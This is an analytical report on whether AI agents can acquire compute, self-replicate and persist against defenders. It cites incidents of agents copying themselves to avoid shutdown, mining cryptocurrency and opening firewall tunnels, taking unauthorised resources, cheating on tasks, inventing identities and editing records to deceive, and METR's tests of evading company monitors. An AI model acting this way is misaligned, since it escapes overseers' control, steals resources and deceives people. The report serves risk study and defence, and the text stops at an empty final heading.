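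An agent has already tried this without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's cloud firewall reported that the training servers were probing the company's internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. The alerts recurred at irregular times in several training runs, so the researchers compared them with records of the agent's activity. The alerts matched episodes in which the agent had used tools and run code, and the logs contained the commands that had caused the traffic.

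The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also connected an Alibaba server to an outside computer in a way that lets someone outside get past a firewall. None of its tasks required either action. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention, but its headline overstates the evidence. ROME broke out of its intended restricted environment, but it was still running on Alibaba's servers when the alerts came. In its account of the incident, the team does not report how much the agent mined or describe it spending money or copying itself. It is unclear why the agent mined. It may have been trying to keep itself running or imitating code from its training data, and the firewall's records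 would look much the same in either case.

The incident does weaken the assumption that an agent would take up mining only if a criminal told it to. It also shows the drawback of stealing computing power, since the mining set off alarms and the team tracked down the cause. Theft lowers the cost of a copy, which raises b, but it also gives the victim a reason to look for the thief, which raises d. Other thieves may remove copies too. The security company Trend Micro found that gangs mining on stolen cloud machines delete one another's software and switch off the machines' security features. A copy that mines also has to divide its machine's processing time between mining and running the agent's own model.

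### Where defenders can cut copies off

A working copy depends on several things that other people control, and the table lists the main ones. Some measures reduce R by stopping copies that are already running, which raises d. Others reduce it mainly by preventing new copies, which lowers b.

| Point of control | Effect | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a commercial model | Copies that rely on that company's model stop working | Copies with their own weights |
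| Cloud accounts | Rented machines shut down | Copies on stolen machines or with other providers |
| Payments | Copies stop when their prepaid time runs out | Copies that pay for nothing |
| Websites that host weights | New copies cannot download the model there | Copies already running, and new ones that get the weights from their parent |
| Repair and cleaning of devices | Cleaning removes a copy, and repairing the flaw keeps it from returning | Devices that nobody maintains |

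Cutting off access to a commercial model is the strongest control over copies that depend on it. Taking an open-weight model off a website helps only if few people have already downloaded it, which is unlikely for any model capable enough to be a concern.

Restricting payments is less effective if the copies use cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds its secret key controls the money. Defenders can still put pressure on the businesses that accept the money. The copies may each have a separate wallet, share one with their developer, or keep their own and pass some of the surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. If so, the first self-funding populations would have a person behind them and a trail of payments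 leading to that person.

### What old botnets suggest

Defenders have long struggled to remove unwanted software from other people's machines. In 2008, the Conficker worm built a botnet, a group of infected computers controlled remotely, by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Security companies and researchers took over the web addresses its makers could have used to send commands, but many computers stayed infected for years because their owners never noticed the infection or never installed the patch.

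Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords. Restarting a device removed the program, but Mirai could soon infect it again unless the owner also changed the password. In the model's terms, restarting raised d but did not change b.

Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. Its copies shared a weakness because they all accepted updates from the servers that controlled them. In 2021 police in several countries seized those servers and used them to send the infected computers an update that removed the program. Emotet was spreading again before the end of the year, but it needed people to rebuild it. An agent able to adapt might do that work itself.

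Even slow copying can outpace removal if infected devices are cleaned slowly. If a device stays infected for 200 days on average, d is 0.005 per day, and a copy that makes one new copy every 100 days has an R of 2. Few owners would ever inspect a device like the television boxes on which Zhou and Freeman ran a model.

The comparison with botnets is limited because most botnet programs use little of a machine's power and give its owner no reason to investigate, whereas a copy that runs a capable model should be easier to notice. Qu and colleagues mention botnets for a different reason, as an example of something that looked marginal at first but had lasting effects.

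### Could weak rogue agents hold out?

Researchers disagree about how long agents of roughly human ability could survive if governments and companies tried hard to remove them. Those who think the agents could survive such an effort usually expect that it would be difficult to find every copy, but they don't expect the agents to control much of the world's computing power.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control would affect how common such agents are but could not rule them out, because nobody can recall open weights and hardware is difficult to police. Suitable processors are spread around the world in data centres, offices and gaming computers, and some companies rent them out without asking many questions. Agents with money could pay people to buy or rent machines for them. They could also split into dozens of separate groups with different accounts and methods.

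Sceptics answer that copies become easier to find as they multiply and become more active. They think stopping agents from paying for computing power would be easier than stopping them from committing crimes to get the money. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence raises the familiar objection that a full language model needs too many resources to spread like a small worm. He is more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

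Competition is another reason for doubt. A rogue agent would have to compete for processors and customers with companies and governments that run models at least as good, at lower cost and without having to hide. If many people can offer the same service with the same model, the price of the service will fall towards the cost of providing it, and an agent with higher costs than its rivals will lose money. Better models would not remove this disadvantage, because the agent's rivals would have them too.

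This argument is strong for agents that would support themselves through honest work, and the losses in the business tests fit it. It is much weaker for agents that steal, since an agent on a stolen machine does not have to match anyone's prices. Defenders can also use AI to search records for intruders and repair flaws sooner. That should help most at well-run companies, which can install the repairs, but it will do less for devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

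Both sides could be right if the removal rate rises with the population. Suppose that b is 0.15, and that d is 0.10 for a handful of copies but rises by 0.01 for every 100 copies, because a larger population leaves more traces. Growth then stops at about 500 copies, where d equals b. One side would be right that the agents survive, and the other would be right that they never become numerous.

However, removal could become less effective as the population grows. Suppose that b is still 0.15 and that investigators can remove at most 15 copies a day. Below 100 copies, they can remove copies faster than the agents make them, and the population shrinks. Above 100, the agents make more than 15 new copies a day and the investigators fall further behind. If nobody removed any copies at first, a population of ten would grow past 100 in a little over two weeks.

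## The threat models that follow from compute and copying

Compute and copying could lead to harm by producing a population of agents that nobody can remove. Agents can also do damage on machines that their owner could switch off at any time, or under the direction of people who want the damage done. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses "threat model" to mean an account of how an ability could lead to harm and how large or likely the harm might be. The table lists four threat models that depend on how long agents run, how many there are or how far they spread.

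| Case | Who starts it | Whose computing power | What adds most to the danger | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading agent released on purpose | A criminal or a state | The attacker's at first, then the victims' | Spread and repeated attempts | Repairing flaws and cleaning machines |
| Agent spreading on its own initiative | The agent, against everyone's wishes | Stolen or rented machines | Spread | Removing copies faster than they multiply |
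| Unauthorised copies inside an AI company | An agent that the company already uses | The company's | Length and number | An investigation and a shutdown |
| Authorised team exceeding its task | A company or customer with a legitimate job | The operator's | Number | Ending the runs or narrowing the agents' access |

One way to judge how much compute and copying matter to a threat is to consider whether a single run of the same model, with no copies and a small budget, would be equally dangerous. If it would, the danger comes from raw capability, and an ordinary single-run evaluation can measure it. If not, that evaluation will miss part of the danger.

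### Criminals and states that release a self-spreading agent

Anyone who releases a worm needs a way into other people's machines. Halstead and Righetti, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied worms that destroy or encrypt data and concluded that finding a way in is much harder than the rest of the work. The most powerful ways in, which they call elite exploits, work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control of the machine and don't need the user to click on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked shortly before the attacks.

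If a model could write an elite exploit in one run, an attacker could build the exploit into an ordinary worm, which would then spread without a model. A single run could therefore be as dangerous as thousands, so the threat depends on the model's capability. More compute would still help if the model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, but the attacker would need it only before releasing the worm.

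Many people might use such an exploit if they had one. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of systems, until better security made this much harder. In 2025, Halstead and Righetti began surveying about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents were asked to suppose that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months.

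Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a survey of this size can indicate only the order of magnitude. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative.

The single-run test has a different result for the worm that Guan and colleagues built in a laboratory, because one run against one machine would have been much less dangerous. In a passage that Clark quotes, the researchers call individual attempts to break in inherently fragile. The worm succeeded because other copies, each with a new line of reasoning, retried machines that earlier attempts had failed to break into.

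Attackers have some reason to hesitate before releasing an agent that copies itself. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code happened to contain a kill switch. An agent that chooses its own route would probably be even harder to confine. That may deter a state with allies to protect or a gang that wants to stay out of the news, but it would be less of a deterrent to someone who simply wants to cause damage.

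### Attacks that people already run with agents

Criminals can benefit from cheap computing power without a self-spreading agent. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers combine software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

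The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and that the tools don't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. But compared with people working without such tools, the agents work faster, search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. Their activity is noisy, so it is easy to detect for now, and the NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

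This is reassuring about defence, but also some of the best evidence that effort that is easy to scale adds danger by itself. One small run would be no worse than an attempt by a typical human attacker, so the rise must come mainly from the number and persistence of the attempts. Martin describes people using the agents as tools and does not mention an agent that spread by itself.

Cheap attempts can make small targets worth attacking. Suppose that one organisation in 200 has left a password exposed, and that an agent can check an organisation for $2. Each password found then costs the attacker $400 on average. If a person charging $400 a day needed a day for each check, each password would cost $80,000. Many small businesses would be worth attacking at $400 but not at $80,000. CleverHans, the laboratory behind the adaptive worm, similarly argues that attackers have usually concentrated on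 valuable targets because attacks take so much time and computing power, but that a worm running on a small model makes every connected machine a possible target, if only as a base for the next attack.

Raw capability is rising too. On December 1, a week after its report on familiar weaknesses, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. If models can do this cheaply, more of the criminal threat will come from what a single run can achieve.

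The agency's officials differ in emphasis about who will benefit from AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The agency's annual report, published in November, says defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack and can change them. These views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders catch up later, but the annual report adds that defenders will have to invest to realise their advantage. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

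### An agent that spreads on its own initiative

An agent might also spread when nobody wants it to. It could make copies because they help with a task, or because training has left it with a tendency to avoid shutdown. The evidence for such tendencies includes ROME, which mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and agents at Fudan University that copied themselves after finding signs of a planned shutdown. Both cases happened on the researchers' own machines, and neither led to a population of copies that supported itself elsewhere.

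A single run would not pose the same danger, because switching off one machine would end it. As Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes, that is not enough once working copies exist elsewhere. Raw capability still determines how much harm each copy can do. A thousand copies of an agent that can install itself and send spam would be a familiar nuisance, but they would be an emergency if the agent could break into hospitals.

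Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, expects that it will soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* includes both his warning and an objection from Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security. O'Reilly compares the environments used to test such copying to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

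The size of the best models is another obstacle. According to Nolan, some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 2.5 terabytes, and one copy would need at least 32 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thousand copies would need 32,000. Few places have that many processors, and their owners would probably notice if someone else was using them. Small open-weight models can run on ordinary machines that nobody watches, but they are less capable.

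The agents that could do the most harm are therefore currently the easiest to find. Ladish's warning depends on how capable a model can become while remaining small enough to run on widely available hardware. Small models improved rapidly in the replication experiments, which supports him on this point, and O'Reilly's objection does not address that point.

### Unauthorised copies inside an AI company

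An AI company already has the processors that an escaped agent would have to find. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examines whether agents working inside such companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). It used six benchmarks and gave the agents eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own systems. It also collected past incidents of agents deceiving people or exceeding their instructions. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model to test the company's monitoring.

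METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the agents could take about as much computing power as the employee they were working for, start other agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight. At Anthropic, that much computing power might be enough to run about one copy of a leading model.

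The motive for a rogue deployment is mundane. Companies train agents hard to complete tasks and usually limit each agent's computing power, so an agent that gets more is more likely to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had instructions to use an older model through a particular account that had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scoring would check only its results, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. It also tried to cheat about 80% of the time on one programming task that METR had made very difficult. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

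Agents have the opportunity largely because they often inherit all the permissions of the employee who runs them, so that they don't slow the work by stopping to ask for approval. METR also found that the companies' monitoring was uneven and had gaps.

Even so, METR judged that the agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. To last for weeks, an agent would have to keep its access, set up spare copies and communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces. If anyone noticed something odd, its transcripts, command histories and billing records would all have to be consistent with one another.

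The agents were bad at this kind of work. Their attempts to disguise commands made the commands more conspicuous, and their justifications were incoherent. Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did barely better than chance at telling the two groups apart. He estimated that a hostile model taking enough actions to achieve anything significant would be caught within days or, at most, weeks.

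Persistence helps the defender in this setting, because every further action is another chance to notice the agent. If each action has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the agent would get through 20 actions undetected 82% of the time, but 500 actions less than 1% of the time. This is the same repeated-attempts formula as before, but now the defender is the one who needs only one success.

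The result of the single-run test is therefore mixed. One run could start a minimal deployment, so that step depends only on the agent's capability and an available opening. But one extra copy adds little to what the agent could already do, and serious harm would usually require many copies or weeks of work. The main exception is a quick, irreversible act, such as sending the company's weights to an outsider. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, which makes this harder for an agent working through one employee's account.

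METR's judgement applies to the models and companies it examined in early 2026. It expected more robust deployments to become "substantially more plausible" within months and planned to repeat the exercise later in the year. Agents' weakness at strategy and concealment is also a poor safeguard, since AI companies are trying hard to make their models better at long-term planning.

### An authorised team that exceeds its task

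OpenAI started every one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. They had permission to run but went far beyond their task. Agents like these do not need to steal computing power or copy themselves, because their operator has already supplied the machines and the copies.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes two other incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. Some edited under an administrator's name, and one created a lookalike account by replacing a letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before it became public.

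The other incident happened during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade one of its maintainers to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. The agent had found a way around some network restrictions, which triggered the institute's security alert.

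These incidents differ on the single-run test. METR doubted that even a very long-lived agent could have reached some of the July group's milestones alone, so a single small run would not have posed the same danger. The wiki was useful only because other agents could read it. By contrast, the agent at the AI Security Institute invented its collaborators, so its deception did not depend on real copies. An evaluation of one agent could in principle have revealed that deception, given enough time and realistic access to the outside world.

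Raw capability also seems to explain many of the year's other incidents. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A single run can do this if it has access to the internet. Blocking that access would do more to prevent such cases than limiting the number of copies.

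The operator of a team of agents can usually stop it quickly, because the operator controls the machines it runs on. Noticing a problem among thousands of runs that the operator intended is harder. More agents also make it more likely that one will find a way to escape and tell the others.

### Human misuse, loss of control and the word "rogue"

Some people, such as the consultant Jeff Watkins, regard human misuse as the nearer danger, and they have the stronger evidence about the present. Attackers already use agents. They do not need to wait for an agent that can run a business or evade an investigation, because they can do those things themselves. They can also use a model whose safety training they have removed.

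Those who stress loss of control worry mostly about whether anyone could recover from a mistake. Police can arrest a gang or seize its servers, and a government can threaten another state with retaliation, but neither approach works on copies that have no operator. If such copies became established on machines that nobody could identify, people would not learn that this was possible until it was too late to prevent. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a danger that is easy to reverse.

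Misuse can also turn into loss of control without any change in the model. Suppose a criminal is arrested a month after releasing an agent that has its own weights. The agent's copies could keep running and following their last instructions, with nobody left to benefit or to call them off. Measures that make copies easier to find and remove would help with both dangers, but training a model never to spread unprompted would do little about a criminal who retrains it.

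The word "rogue" adds to the disagreement. Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, objects that it treats agents too much like people and hides important issues, though he calls some of the behaviour worrying. His objection is reasonable where the word distracts from human decisions. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents on a test that included impossible tasks, and a criminal who releases a worm is responsible for what it does.

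METR's definition avoids much of this problem because it depends on whether people know about a set of agents and have permitted it to run. An agent can meet the definition without anything like resentment or a wish for freedom, as when it takes extra computing power to finish its work. The definition does not cover an agent that a criminal releases on purpose or a team that its operator started, though headlines often call such teams "rogue" too. Calling the July agents "rogue" suggests that they had escaped from OpenAI, but all of them were running on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

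## What would show that a threshold has been crossed

In December 2024, the Fudan group reported that agents built on two open-weight models had crossed a red line by copying themselves. According to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), none of 18 models tested by July 2025 had crossed a red line for self-replication, although the 18 included the same two. The two groups used different tests and defined the red line differently. The Fudan group considered it crossed when an agent made a working copy of itself without human help. Shanghai AI Lab reserved its red line for intolerable risks, which would require a developer to suspend development or deployment, and set a lower yellow line as an early warning. Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication, but several that reason at length before answering crossed it.

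A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are needed. It is useful only if people can tell when a model has reached it, and they don't yet agree on what to measure for persistence.

### A skill, a budget or a rate of growth

Most tests of replication measure a skill, such as installing a working copy of the agent on another machine. Testers can check this in a closed laboratory before release, and others can repeat the test. But a skill threshold can miss a new ability until it becomes reliable. Air and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 left no working copy in any of the 85 runs it did not refuse, so it would fail an ordinary skill test. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%. At 3.5%, someone who could pay for 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

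A skill threshold can also trigger a warning too early. An agent that copies itself onto one prepared machine may be unable to find a second machine or keep the copy running for a week.

A threshold can instead be defined as the amount of money a weaker agent needs to match a stronger one that people already consider dangerous. Suppose the stronger agent succeeds in 10% of runs and the weaker one in 0.1%. About 105 independent attempts give the weaker agent the same 10% chance. At $5 an attempt, that costs about $530, and almost any attacker could afford this. At $5,000 an attempt, it costs more than $500,000, which any government could afford but most criminals could not.

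This definition accounts for what longer runs, repeated attempts and extra copies add. It suits misuse well, because whether the threshold has been crossed can differ between a teenager and an intelligence agency. It needs frequent updating because attempts keep getting cheaper. It also fits poorly when nobody is paying for the compute, as with a worm that runs on its victims' processors.

Some thresholds for automated AI research already include limits on resources. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for agents that could rapidly improve AI systems to the point of catastrophe. It applies only if they could do so with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its threshold for automated research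 at models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five. A threshold for replication could include a similar limit on the cost of each working copy.

The third option is the reproduction number R. An agent would cross this threshold if each copy made, on average, more than one new copy despite realistic efforts to remove it. R depends on the agent's skill, its money, the supply of vulnerable machines and the speed of the defenders, so a mediocre agent would cross the threshold if nobody bothered to remove it, and even a brilliant one would fall short if it couldn't find machines to run on.

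R is difficult to establish because it depends on the targets and defenders as well as the model. Air and colleagues' agent left a working copy in 6% of its runs against the third target in the chain. Suppose a copy made one such attempt every hour and never ran out of equally weak targets. If defenders took two days to remove it, R would be about 2.9, which is over the threshold. If they took 12 hours, the same model would be under the threshold, with an R of about 0.7. Measuring R directly would also mean releasing the agent, so testers have to estimate it from its parts.

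R also leaves out harm that doesn't depend on spread. The July group that attacked Hugging Face never had to copy itself, because OpenAI had started all its members. The budget is the most informative measure for misuse, while R is the one that matters for uncontrolled spread. A skill test is mainly an easy way to find the agents that need closer study.

### The evidence in order of strength

The table arranges possible evidence from weakest to strongest, with the closest published results from 2025 and 2026.

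| Evidence | Closest published result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | Black and colleagues, 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually succeeded within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks | Whether an agent can combine the skills |
| A full copy on an undefended target | The Fudan group, 2025, with a login supplied; Air and colleagues, 2026, by breaking in | Whether the copy can make another |
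| A chain of copies | Air and colleagues, 2026: copies on three further machines after one prompt | Whether a chain can survive defenders and find its own targets |
| Survival for weeks against active defenders | None | Whether copies can replace those that defenders remove |
| Growth outside the laboratory | No confirmed case | How large the population would become |

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require an agent to combine several abilities over long periods in real-world environments, and that this was beyond current systems. In June, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, stated that agents could not yet replicate fully autonomously using publicly available techniques. But that assessment relied on work from 2025. In May 2026, Air and colleagues had already shown agents breaking into machines,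 copying themselves and repeating both steps without help. Bengio and colleagues' wider point still holds, because that chain lasted less than three hours and the researchers had prepared every machine.

The closest evidence on whether agents can survive against defenders is mostly negative. METR's David Rein thought Anthropic would catch a hostile model doing anything significant within weeks, Alibaba's firewall exposed ROME's mining, and the July agents could not restart themselves once their runs had ended. This evidence all comes from agents on their developers' own computers, where defenders have far better records than the owner of a television box has.

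An agent can also act on the real internet without replicating there. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public website that supplies most of the packages Python programmers install. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions. The incident is evidence that an agent can get harmful code into a place from which it could spread widely, but it is not evidence of replication, because the package was not a copy of the agent.

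No case has been confirmed in the wild, but this is better evidence against a large, clumsy population of agents than against a small, careful one. *Signals in the Noise* warns that early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, but a more capable agent might pace its activity and hide behind legitimate-looking work.

An agent doesn't have to pass every easier test to do something harder. For example, an agent that fails to forge an identity card may never need one if it runs on stolen machines. Failure at one skill is therefore reassuring only if the agent can't succeed without it.

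None of these steps requires the agent to act unprompted, so evidence about propensity comes from other experiments. Air and colleagues cite one by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In another, by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. *Signals in the Noise* describes models moving a different model's weights to another server to prevent its deletion. These tests gave the models a reason and an opportunity to copy, so they are weak evidence about how often models would do so in ordinary use.

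### What would count against a crossing

If extra computing power stops helping an agent, adding more of it cannot take the agent across the threshold. If an agent's success stayed the same between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and between 100 attempts and 1,000, that would suggest it lacked some ability that persistence cannot supply. The AI Security Institute saw no such plateau in its simulated network attacks, but nobody has published a comparable curve for the whole replication process.

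Chains that die out would also be evidence against a crossing. A single extinct chain is weak evidence, because a chain that starts from one copy often dies out even when R is well above 1. If ten independent chains all died out, rapid growth would be unlikely, but slow growth would still be possible. If R were 1.1, all ten would die out about 39% of the time.

It also matters why a chain weakens. In Air and colleagues' chain experiment, the success rate fell at each step. The agents got better at breaking in, taking full control of the second target in 94% of runs compared with 64% for the first, but they got worse at what came afterwards. Each target also had a different weakness, so these results can't show whether the copies had deteriorated. A success rate that fell with each generation against the same target would be much stronger evidence that they had.

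Some of the best evidence against a crossing might come from surveys of computers, with no agent involved. A survey would lower any estimate of R if it showed that vulnerable machines with suitable processors are rare, or that their owners usually clean them within hours.

Negative results quickly become outdated, though. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, left a working copy in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

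### How Anthropic's policy changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) a trigger for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards against misuse and the theft of model weights. Anthropic measured ARA with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines as the ability to do a wide range of such software tasks autonomously. Reaching the checkpoint would not automatically require ASL-3. The company would aim to meet or come close to the ASL-3 security standard, publish an update, and start testing for its full threshold for automated AI research. It saw the checkpoint as a step towards systems that might earn their own revenue and use it to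 run copies of themselves in large operations that would be hard to shut down.

Anthropic said it had adopted the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that ARA at the original level did not call for ASL-3. That judgement has held up reasonably well. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and no confirmed population of rogue copies has followed. But Anthropic was explaining its decision only for the original level, and it left open whether a higher level of ARA would need stronger safeguards.

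Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has neither the checkpoint nor a higher level to replace it. The changelog calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and gives no reason specific to replication. Anthropic (2026) gives general reasons in its announcement. Preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected, and evaluation methods could not establish whether a model had passed them. Governments had acted slowly, and a single company might not be able to implement some of the safeguards planned for later levels.

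The ambiguity was already making the threshold hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to do when it reaches a threshold. Under the old policy, it had committed to pause if it reached a capability level without the required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the company dropped this commitment and turned some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, without lowering any existing safeguard. So even if replication had remained a threshold, reaching it would have committed Anthropic to less than before.

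In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the most relevant threshold is "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold fits unauthorised copies inside an AI company better than copies scattered across strangers' machines.

The risk reports that Anthropic publishes alongside the policy cover replication more clearly. The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 lists eight ways that a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights to an outside server and runs there, and another is a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. Anthropic kept both pathways in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. The February report also names evidence that would undermine its conclusions,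 such as a model of similar ability smuggling weights, or a similar amount of data, past comparable protections.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a risk report, a company can revise its estimate after incidents without waiting for a test score, but no particular result obliges it to do anything.

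### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed autonomy as a tracked risk. In the second version, from April 2025, the company moved autonomous replication to a research category, so, as Air and colleagues point out, this risk no longer holds up a model's release. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. Research categories are for dangers that might become severe but don't yet meet this standard.

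The requirement that a risk be measurable is understandable, because a threshold that nobody can test is little use for deciding on a release. Persistence does not fit this requirement well, because its most important quantity depends on defenders and vulnerable machines as well as on the model. However, a population of agents that nobody could remove would be a clear example of irreversible harm.

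Google DeepMind came closest to a threshold for a self-sustaining population. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind dropped that level in its February 2025 revision. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and also considers models that might undermine human control. Clymer and colleagues quote DeepMind's 2025 description of the danger from AI research, which includes the "proliferation of other powerful AI models". That phrase refers to people misusing models to speed up AI progress, so it does not replace the old autonomy level.

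All three companies moved away from a specific threshold for replication between 2024 and 2026, while agents were getting much better at replicating. They may have been right to do so, because the early thresholds were guesses made before anyone had good tests. But the change means that even a striking new result on replication is unlikely to trigger a safeguard by itself.

### European rules and scientists' red lines

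The European Union's AI Act lists models making copies of themselves among the risks of general-purpose models, in a recital (an introductory passage that explains the law). The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When assessing these risks, they should consider, among other abilities, whether a model can replicate itself. The code sets no level at which replication becomes unacceptable and leaves developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

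In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and called for a much stricter red line. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. They are discussing AI research, but the problem is just as serious for replication. In Air and colleagues' longest chain, people approved the first step and gave no help afterwards. Whether the agents crossed the red line depends on whether that first approval covers every later copy. Approval alone does not make replication safe, since a criminal who releases a worm also approves of its copying.

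After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues proposed thresholds for automated AI research, which they call "communication tools, not triggers for action". One danger they describe is self-proliferation, in which agents copy their software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving. Such agents might take months or years to become extremely dangerous. They propose that, before agents can improve themselves rapidly, security should be strong enough to stop them from stealing their own software. This can protect weights that a company keeps private, but not weights that anyone can already download.

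### Does persistence need its own threshold?

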